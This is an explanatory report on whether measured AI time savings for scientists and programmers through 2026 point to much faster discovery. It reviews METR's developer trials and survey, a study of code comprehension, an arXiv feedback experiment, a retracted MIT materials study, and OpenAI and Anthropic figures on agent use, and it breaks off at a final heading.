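# Whether measured AI speedups of scientists through 2026 signal a coming acceleration of discovery

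## The question and the chain of inference behind it

Many scientists now work with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, reason and code. Economists, research institutes and AI companies have tried to measure how much time this saves. Some people who build or study AI think it will deliver many decades of scientific and technological advance within about a decade, a claim this report calls compressed progress. People disagree about whether the time savings measured so far are evidence for this claim, and both sides can cite evidence from 2026.

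AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 problems that professional mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI had solved three of them by the end of July, and the autumn's results went well beyond that. Yet total factor productivity (TFP), the usual proxy for technological progress, hardly moved. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Total Factor Productivity* series shows that TFP grew 1.1 percent over the year to mid-2026, but fell 0.42 percent after adjusting for how hard firms worked their existing staff and machines.

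### What compressed progress means

The best-known version of the claim is Dario Amodei's prediction, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that AI would give biology and medicine their next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction, though he spends much of the essay on what would limit the speedup.

He counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do remotely through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. His examples of what it could do include proving unsolved theorems, so the systems of late 2026 meet at least part of the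 definition, though it is much harder to argue that they meet all of it.

Amodei measures progress by what human biologists would have achieved unaided. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from a handful of tools and techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing and genome sequencing, which appear about once a year. More talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, he argues, because the same few people often make these discoveries, and often make them late. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The example shows that a discovery can be overlooked for decades, though Amodei acknowledges that he is guessing how many others remain. If he is right, the results would include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the end of most cancer, and a doubled human lifespan.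 He expects the same pace in neuroscience. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make the broader claim that a century of technological progress will more likely than not take place in less than a decade, starting when AI can do almost all the cognitive work of human researchers. They use "technological progress" loosely, to cover inventions, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Their examples from the past hundred years include quantum theory, penicillin, the internet and even political ideas.

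A list like that can't be quantified, but in a footnote MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a measurable version, which defines a normal year of progress as 1.25 percent growth in total factor productivity (TFP). A hundred such years would multiply TFP by about 3.5. Achieving the same increase in ten years would require TFP to grow by about 13 percent a year.

Their forecast comes from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

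growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort (the number of researchers, human or AI) and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for duplicated work when many researchers are active at once. The exponent β, set at 2.4, makes each advance harder to find than the last. If S grows by 4 percent a year, roughly its historical pace, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, which is the 1.25 percent above. To make technology grow ten times as fast, S must first jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. After ten years, research effort would be about 600 times its original level.

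The equation assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and they still expect AI to exceed it easily.

Both claims amount to progress at roughly ten times its normal pace, but one could come true without the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could arrive with no advance in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. The cures Amodei predicts could add decades to people's lives but barely change TFP, which measures output rather than years of life. Because both forecasts assume an AI that can replace researchers, studies of weaker tools cannot directly refute either.

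### From a task to the economy

The evidence usually starts with a *speedup*, which is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Studies often report a percentage cut in time instead. The speedup is then 1 divided by the share of the time that remains. An 18 percent cut leaves 0.82 of the original time, so the speedup is 1.22. A 50 percent cut is a speedup of 2. Compressed progress calls for a speedup of 10, which requires a 90 percent cut across everything that research involves.

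A speedup on one task has to carry through several more links in the chain before it produces faster technological progress. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Link | What researchers measure | Unit | When a gain would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Time to finish a defined piece of work, such as coding an analysis | Minutes or hours, compared as a speedup | Immediately |
| Project | Time from the start of a study to its result | Weeks to years | When the project ends |
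| Paper | Papers that scientists post or publish | Papers per scientist per year | Months to a year or two after the work |
| Discovery | Advances in public knowledge, such as proofs, inventions and more efficient algorithms | Dated counts per month or year | Days in mathematics, years in medicine |
| Economy | Labour productivity and TFP | Percentage growth per year | Several years, perhaps decades |

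The evidence gets weaker further down the table. To measure AI's effect on a task, researchers can run a randomized trial, which assigns AI access by chance so that the groups have no other systematic differences. They can't randomly assign AI to whole economies, and studies of papers and discoveries mostly compare scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not, or one year with another. These comparisons are vulnerable to selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. For example, scientists who adopted AI early might well have published more anyway.

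Waiting times also matter. Amodei notes that animal experiments can take months and human ones often take years, so a drug project that began with the tools of 2026 could be going very well and have no results yet. Economic gains take even longer to arrive, and can be hard to recognise even then. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* says that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way.

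Labour productivity, or economic output per hour worked, is another number to watch at the end of the chain. RAND, a research institute, divides its growth into better-quality labour, more capital per worker, and TFP, so a country that builds many data centres can raise its output per hour without any improvement in TFP. Something like this may be happening in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour productivity growth at 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) attributes part of the recent strength to investment and to heavier use of existing workers and machines. Not all the aggregates are flat, then, but it would be hasty to credit the rise to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*,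 a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and science often take evidence that answers one question and use it to settle another.

Experiments can test fairly well whether AI now helps scientists with tasks and projects. Even if it does, science as a whole may not be moving faster, because a researcher who saves an hour may spend it waiting for a reagent or writing a paper that adds little.

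Telling whether discovery is already faster requires counting discoveries. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has assembled such counts from public records. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), reports of software vulnerabilities rose dramatically in 2026 compared with 2025, and discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated too. But the website Human Progress quotes METR as finding no dramatic acceleration in algorithmic and other optimizations. The answer therefore depends on the field. The counts also include only public discoveries, and AI companies may have made others that they haven't disclosed.

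A further question is whether present data point to a large acceleration to come. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives a rough sense of the gap between current speedups and such an acceleration. If AI cut the time needed for all research worldwide by 18 percent, and scientists put every hour saved back into research, effective research effort would rise by 22 percent. With λ at 0.75, technological progress would speed up by about 16 percent, raising TFP growth from 1.25 percent a year to about 1.45 percent. That gain would shrink as the remaining problems got harder.

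Two tenths of a percentage point would be too small to see in the data. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP series swung from an annualized 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to minus 2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Measurement error could also hide it, since research summarised in the International Productivity Monitor (2026) suggests that standard figures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 points a year. Flat TFP is therefore compatible with AI giving every scientist real help. But a speedup of 1.22 is also far smaller than a 600-fold increase in research effort, and a sceptic can fairly ask why anyone would extrapolate from one to the other.

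MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on the inputs to AI rather than on measured speedups. In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these rates let the "population" of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. On this view, human scientists could report modest speedups for years until AI can do the whole job, after which total research effort would rise sharply. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether AI reaches that point. Measured speedups are only indirect evidence of this, because they show which parts of research AI can already take over and which still have to wait for a person, an instrument or a living cell.

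### What AI could do by late 2026

A study's age matters a great deal because the tools change so quickly. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best models of early 2023 answered questions fluently but did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions. Two years later, the best models outscored experts with doctorates on the same kind of question. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) reported that AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour.

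OpenAI also predicted in that document that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. In mathematics, the prediction was about two years too cautious.

By late 2026 researchers were using AI mostly through agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, largely without step-by-step instruction. Agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could work in large teams. A scientist who in 2023 pasted a question into a chat window and checked the answer could, by 2026, hand over an entire analysis and come back the next day.

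MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could generally complete had been doubling about every seven months, which gives a rough way to discount older results. At that rate, the tools in a two-year-old study could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as current tools can. Experiments take months to run and more months to write up, so even a newly published trial usually tests AI that its participants no longer use.

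## Controlled experiments on time saved at research tasks

The most careful randomized trials of whether AI saves time have timed programmers. Many scientists write code, so the results are relevant to them, but these trials don't measure research as a whole.

### How a trial produces a speedup

Participants first write down jobs they intend to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimate how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decides for each job whether they may use AI. The researchers compare how long the two groups of jobs took.

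Making the list first matters because many earlier studies instead counted lines of code or finished tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write wordier code and programmers may split one job into several. For example, Alimena (2026), in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, cites three field experiments in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26 percent more tasks with an AI assistant. That is a speedup of 1.26 if the tasks stayed the same size, which a count of tasks can't show.

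With a fixed list, the calculation is simple:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The speedup is 1 ÷ (1 + change in time), so a change of +25 percent is a speedup of 0.8, meaning AI slowed people down. Researchers often call the percentage itself a "speedup", which Becker and colleagues admit is a "mild abuse of language". A published "18 percent speedup" therefore usually means an 18 percent cut in time.

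With only a few hundred tasks, chance can put more of the hard ones on one side. Researchers correct for this using the participants' own advance estimates. In simplified form, they fit

log(actual time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(estimated time without AI)

and read the effect of AI from b, since the change in time is e^b − 1. The correction can be large. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, tasks with AI took 34 percent longer on a raw comparison but 19 percent longer after adjustment, because the AI group happened to contain slightly harder tasks.

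### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker and colleagues ran that trial for METR between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

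Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, a speedup factor of 0.84. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a large slowdown.

The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and after months of working with and without it, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. They were fairly good at judging their work in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the times the tasks took, but they misjudged the effect of AI. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial, and they were wrong too. On average, 34 economics experts expected a 39 percent cut and 54 machine-learning experts expected 38 percent.

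Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it when they shouldn't have. They also knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best, which fits this account, but the sample is too small to separate the causes.

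The design also has weaknesses. The developers reported their own times and always knew whether they were using AI. METR checked some of this against the recordings and found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54. The slowdown also held up under other ways of measuring and estimating it, but the study included only 16 developers.

### From programmers to scientists

Those 16 people were all programmers, and rather unusual ones. A physicist who has maintained the same simulation package for ten years is in a similar position and might well have lost time to AI in early 2025, but a biologist who needs a short script to plot a new dataset is writing new code, with no unwritten conventions to violate. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. If most scientists' programming is like that, the trial understates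 how much AI helped them even then.

This evidence does not apply to the hours that scientists spend at the bench, in the field or waiting for results. Alimena, a physicist at the German research centre DESY, warns that the METR trial and the field experiments may not be representative of high-energy physics. She also suggests that if code becomes easy to write, researchers may test ambitious ideas that they would otherwise have dropped. Science could then explore more ideas without any project finishing sooner, and experiments that time fixed tasks would miss this effect.

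The trial's age is now a bigger limitation than its participants. It tested tools current in the first half of 2025, when developers mostly worked alongside the AI and approved its suggestions. Handing whole jobs to agents became common only later that year.

### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test newer AI tools and reported the results the following February (METR 2026). Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks.

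AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers (interval for the change: −38 to +9 percent) and 4 percent for the new ones (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero. At face value, the returning group went from a slowdown to a useful speedup in less than a year, although the earlier figure covers all 16 developers and the later one only the ten who came back.

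METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect had grown. It ran into several problems, which don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

The main problem with the trial is that developers increasingly refused to take part, because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Those who refused were the ones who expected the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, the trial lost the developers with the largest speedups, and its estimate of the speedup is too low.

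Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part told METR that they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If he was right about the times, AI would have sped up those tasks tenfold, so leaving them out also makes the estimate too low.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less worthwhile. METR thinks the lower rate added to the selection effect, which would also have biased the estimate downwards. The pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare too, since part of the difference between their results may come from who was willing to work at the lower rate.

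Some developers left tasks unfinished that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR doesn't say which way this biases the results. Most likely, developers abandoned the tasks that were going slowly, which would make work without AI look faster than it was and understate AI's benefit.

Time savings are harder to measure when developers run agents in parallel. A developer might set an agent to work and switch to an unrelated task while she waits. Recording the whole wait would overstate the time she spent on the AI task, while recording only the minutes she spent giving instructions would understate it by leaving out the time she needed to get back into the task. METR says only that the times are unreliable for people who work this way, and the error could go in either direction.

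Some developers also said that their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or testing they added. A time comparison ignores these differences, so it could overstate or understate AI's benefit, depending on which version was better.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. The forum writer TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated how far off it might be. Across all developers, AI cut time by 6 percent. The cut was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest, so the predictions were somewhat informative. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that they resembled the high end of those observed. This raised the cut to about 20 percent, a speedup of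 1.25. TFD chose values that favor a large effect and doesn't offer the result as a best guess.

It is still not an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. Suppose that AI made half of the developers' work, measured by the time it would take by hand, ten times faster, and that the other half showed the pooled 6 percent cut in time. Total time would fall by 48 percent, a 1.9-fold speedup. This is an extreme case, since METR believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, but the measured figures alone cannot rule it out.

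| Estimate | Change in time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2 to +39) | 0.84 (0.98 to 0.72) |
| Measured in follow-up, returning developers | −18% (−38 to +9) | 1.22 (1.61 to 0.92) |
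| Measured in follow-up, new developers | −4% (−15 to +9) | 1.04 (1.18 to 0.92) |
| Follow-up, everyone pooled (TFD) | −6% | 1.06 |
| Follow-up, rough allowance for selection (TFD) | −20% | 1.25 |

### What people feel they gain

As of early December 2026, METR's website listed no newer developer trial. METR's later work includes a survey of people's impressions and an assessment of research acceleration inside Anthropic, which belongs with AI companies' internal measurements.

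METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students and 71 researchers, so the sample is closer to working scientists than either trial's was. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more *value* they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

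One of METR's examples shows how a large speedup can add little research value. A researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, so she can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9. But she would never have built the website by hand, and it adds little to her research. Trials can fix the task list in advance to try to exclude such work, but surveys count all of it.

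There are good reasons to discount even the value figures. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the history of such estimates well, reported the lowest gains of any group, though they may be overcorrecting or may do different work.

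The earlier trial suggests a rough correction. Developers in that trial thought AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, a slowdown, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents did the same, their reported speedup of 3 would really be about 2. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the factor stays constant across people, tools or years. The survey results also give reason for caution because respondents put their speedup for March 2025 at a median of 1.3, very close to what the trial's developers believed at the time, when the measured times showed a slowdown.

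Even so, the respondents put their gain in value at 2 for March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. Constant exaggeration wouldn't produce that rise. The rise is in the same direction as the two trials' results and is probably real, although people who remember last year's tools as poor may be exaggerating the contrast.

### Finished code that its author can't explain

Experiments that time a task also leave out the work that follows it. Scientists often have to debug, defend or extend their code months later, and that takes longer if they never understood it.

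In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people: 47 students, 14 professional developers and 8 software-engineering researchers. Each participant did one task with AI and another without it, in random order, and so served as their own comparison (a *crossover* design). The tasks were small, such as adding features to a version of the game Snake, and participants had up to 75 minutes for each. The experimenters scored the results out of 100 against a checklist. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about the code each person had produced, which participants answered without AI while looking at the code.

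Median completeness rose from 35 without AI to 84 with it, while the median share of correct answers fell from 100 percent to 87.5 percent. A statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks estimates a smaller loss of understanding, about 6 percentage points. The loss was much larger among master's students writing a set of software tests from scratch, the task where AI helped most. On that task, median completeness rose from 42.5 to 100, and the median share of correct answers fell from 100 percent to 67 percent.

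The experiment provides weaker evidence of time saved. The median time fell from 63 minutes to 43, which would be a speedup of nearly 1.5 times. But the effect disappeared when Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked only at the first session, where no earlier task could have influenced the result, and they decline to draw strong conclusions about speed. The gain in completeness was still present in the first session.

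Martin-Lopez and colleagues deliberately chose popular kinds of program that LLMs handle well. Their participants started from nothing or from fairly short programs, while METR's developers worked in million-line projects they already knew. This probably explains much of the difference between the doubling of completed work in the first study and the 19 percent slowdown in METR's.

Other programming experiments also found no gain in understanding from AI tools. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao and Haque (2025) gave students GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for work on existing code. The students performed much better with it, but their comprehension of the code didn't improve. Those who understood more kept inspecting and revising the code, so how people use the tool may matter as much as whether they have it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports higher productivity but poorer understanding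 with coding agents, which do more of the work unsupervised.

Alimena argues that working code used to be decent evidence that a physicist understood the computation behind a result, and that AI weakens this evidence. The physicist must then spend time on validation that writing the code once partly provided. Measurements of time saved on a task leave out this extra work unless it happens before timing ends.

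### Sending AI feedback to 31,020 papers

One large randomized experiment did involve scientists and their real work, though it didn't measure time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took papers that researchers had posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, a public site for papers that mostly haven't yet been peer reviewed. The team randomly selected some of the papers and emailed their authors a link to a private page with an LLM's review, suggestions for a better title and a grammar check, while the other authors weren't contacted.

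The team excluded papers whose authors had posted a new version before the emails went out, which left 31,020. It counted new versions over the following month. Papers in the feedback group averaged 0.005 more revisions than the others, a relative increase of 12.55 percent.

The two figures describe the same effect and together imply that authors who received no feedback posted about 0.04 revisions per paper that month, or one for every 25 papers. The feedback added one more for every 200 papers, or roughly 78 extra revisions across the 15,542 papers in the feedback group.

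The feedback must have had a larger effect on authors who read it than the average suggests, because the average includes everyone who ignored the email. Most authors also had little reason to post a new version that month, so a small average effect doesn't mean the feedback was nearly useless. But the comparison group received no email, so some of the effect may have come from reminding authors about their papers. Wang and colleagues think a reminder is unlikely to explain the whole effect, partly because authors who received feedback also used slightly more LLM-generated text in their papers over the next year. They didn't test this with an email containing no feedback, because they feared people would dismiss it as spam.

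Revisions rose most clearly among authors outside English-speaking countries (by 19.9 percent) and early-career researchers (by 18.9 percent). Wang and colleagues found no clear effect for authors in English-speaking countries or for senior researchers. These results fit the idea that AI feedback helps most where colleagues' comments are hard to get. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects don't differ reliably.

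A revision doesn't necessarily improve a paper. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found some signs of more substantive changes in the feedback group, but they describe that analysis as exploratory. Responding to comments also takes time, so the feedback may have initially slowed these authors down. The experiment shows that LLM feedback, even from 2024 models, could change what some scientists did with their papers, but it doesn't provide an estimate of time saved.

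### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to provide a randomized measurement of discovery in a working laboratory, something all these experiments lack. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an AI tool that proposed new materials to 1,018 scientists at a large American company. The company had supposedly introduced the tool to randomly chosen teams in three waves from May 2022, so that he could compare teams that had it with teams still waiting.

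Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. He called this the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development. If true, the results would have shown that much of the gain from faster tasks persisted through most of the steps to a new product.

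The paper became leading evidence before any journal had reviewed it. Futurism reported that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, and that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic". Its claims were unusually specific, and both optimists and pessimists could cite them. Toner-Rodgers reported that output rose by 81 percent among the top tenth of scientists while the bottom third gained little, and that 82 percent of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

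In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science began asking questions about the paper, according to the newsletter *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*. On 16 May, MIT announced after an internal review that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, as quoted in The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025). MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the institute.

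An early critic of the paper, writing for the Good Science Project, says that spotting its problems took no special skill. He read the whole paper, including the appendices, and asked whether a first-year graduate student could have classified 3,000 sets of technical lab notes by hand, or done so much fieldwork and coding in a year with no co-authors. Anyone could have asked the same questions in November 2024, but few did, perhaps because many people had been waiting for such a result.

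None of the paper's numbers should now be used as evidence, including the widely repeated finding that AI helps the best scientists most. MIT's decision doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists either, so the question is as open as it was before the paper appeared.

### What the trials support, and why they are getting harder to run

Without the materials study, the trials support fairly modest conclusions. AI can more than double how much people finish on short, self-contained programming tasks, but it somewhat reduces their understanding. In early 2025 it slowed experts down in large projects they knew well. By early 2026 it was probably speeding similar people up, though nobody has measured by how much with any precision. The best available figures for that work are speedups of about 1.0 to 1.3 times. Compressed progress would require a speedup of roughly 10 times across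 all of research. No trial described here found a speedup close to that, but none tested the agents of late 2026, and METR's participants held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

That last problem will get worse as AI improves, because a trial needs people to do some of their work without AI, and doing so will become a bigger sacrifice. Trials will also become more expensive. If a job takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, METR, at its reduced rate of $50 an hour, pays $100 when the job is randomly assigned to allow AI and $1,000 when it isn't.

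METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. More people might accept working without AI if trials were shorter and better paid, but such trials would cover less of their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. METR could also set everyone the same task, as many earlier experiments did. One of those found that AI cut the time by 56 percent, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and code for one had probably appeared many times in the LLM's training data.

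## What AI companies measure in their own research

Researchers at AI companies use the newest agents every day, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures on how much of the work those agents do. The figures come from real projects and are more current than any trial. But neither company has reported a comparison group of researchers working without AI, so the figures don't directly measure a speedup.

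### Why AI research should speed up first

If AI is starting to accelerate science, AI research is the most likely place to see it, partly because its researchers use AI heavily. OpenAI found that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. AI researchers can also use models that their companies haven't released, and they do most of their work on computers. An experiment usually means training or testing a model, so an agent can write the code, start the run and read the result without waiting for cells to grow, as in biology. Some runs still take weeks, though, and need chips that other teams want.

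AI companies call the process in which AI helps build its own successors *recursive self-improvement*. If AI research doesn't speed up, fields with more laboratory work are unlikely to speed up soon. Faster AI research might give biologists better AI sooner, but they would still have to wait for their experiments.

OpenAI described its researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and in a November report of the same name. It has a stake in the results because it had publicly promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had the intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

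### What OpenAI spends on agents

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Agent workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day (November report) |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
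| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

The dollar figures value agent use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they measure neither OpenAI's cost of running the agents nor the value of the agents' work. A researcher who switches to a model with twice the price doubles her figure without getting more done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the autumn rise partly to moves to more expensive models, and also to changes in the models' behavior and the software around them.

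The summer rise was also oddly sudden. The programmer Simon Willison noted that median spending climbed from about $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 by late August. People rarely change their habits that fast, so a new model or a new way of running agents seems a more likely cause than researchers gradually learning to delegate.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked, and by mid-August they ran for three times as many. These hours measure how much researchers delegate, and they can overstate or understate how much the agents contribute. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, or three agents can try the same repair, but an agent may also finish in an hour what would take a person a day. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure,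 so the average per researcher covers very different jobs.

OpenAI came closer to measuring value when it asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. If they meant this literally, a team with agents and 60 percent of its people would be as productive as the full team without agents. The agents would then be worth about a 1.67-fold increase in staff (1 ÷ 0.6) or a 1.43-fold increase in computing power (1 ÷ 0.7). Both figures are far smaller than one would expect from 5.7 agent workdays per researcher.

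The question was hypothetical, though, so none of these people had to give up a colleague. In a May 2026 review, METR judged that similar evidence from Anthropic, a survey of its own staff, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR also cited the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys, which its developer trial had shown clearly.

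### How often the agents succeed

The success rates in the table are the most informative of OpenAI's figures because they measure finished work. In seven months, the share of tasks that agents completed without help doubled for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled for longer ones.

A simple example shows how much time doubling the success rate might save. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task herself whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 percent, the task takes 2.8 hours on average, a speedup of only 1.07. At 46 percent, it takes 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4, so the agent goes from barely worth using to quite useful. The real gain could be larger, because an agent that gets stuck may need only a hint. It could be smaller if checking takes longer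 or misses mistakes.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of jobs writing code for *inference and serving* (running finished models for users). Monitoring a run is tedious for people, and problems have clear warning signs. Serving code has to work with a lot of existing software, and may depend on the kind of unwritten knowledge that METR's developers had and their AI tools lacked.

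Because success rates differ so much between types of task, a change in what researchers delegate could account for the whole improvement. For example, agents might succeed on 79 percent of monitoring jobs and 25 percent of serving jobs in both March and October. If researchers delegated only serving jobs in March, but 39 percent monitoring jobs and 61 percent serving jobs in October, the overall rate would rise from 25 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they assign. Such a change could also make the improvement look smaller than it was, since people who trust agents more tend to give them harder work, which lowers the measured rate. Giving the March and October agents the same tasks would show how much the agents themselves improved.

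OpenAI also relies on AI for scoring. For its September report, an AI classifier judged whether each piece of work had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may well have been the messier ones. It changed the method for its November report, so the two reports' success rates aren't comparable. The September report also found that a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

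According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The rise is too large to dismiss as a scoring error, but it doesn't show that the work finished sooner.

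### More code and more experiments

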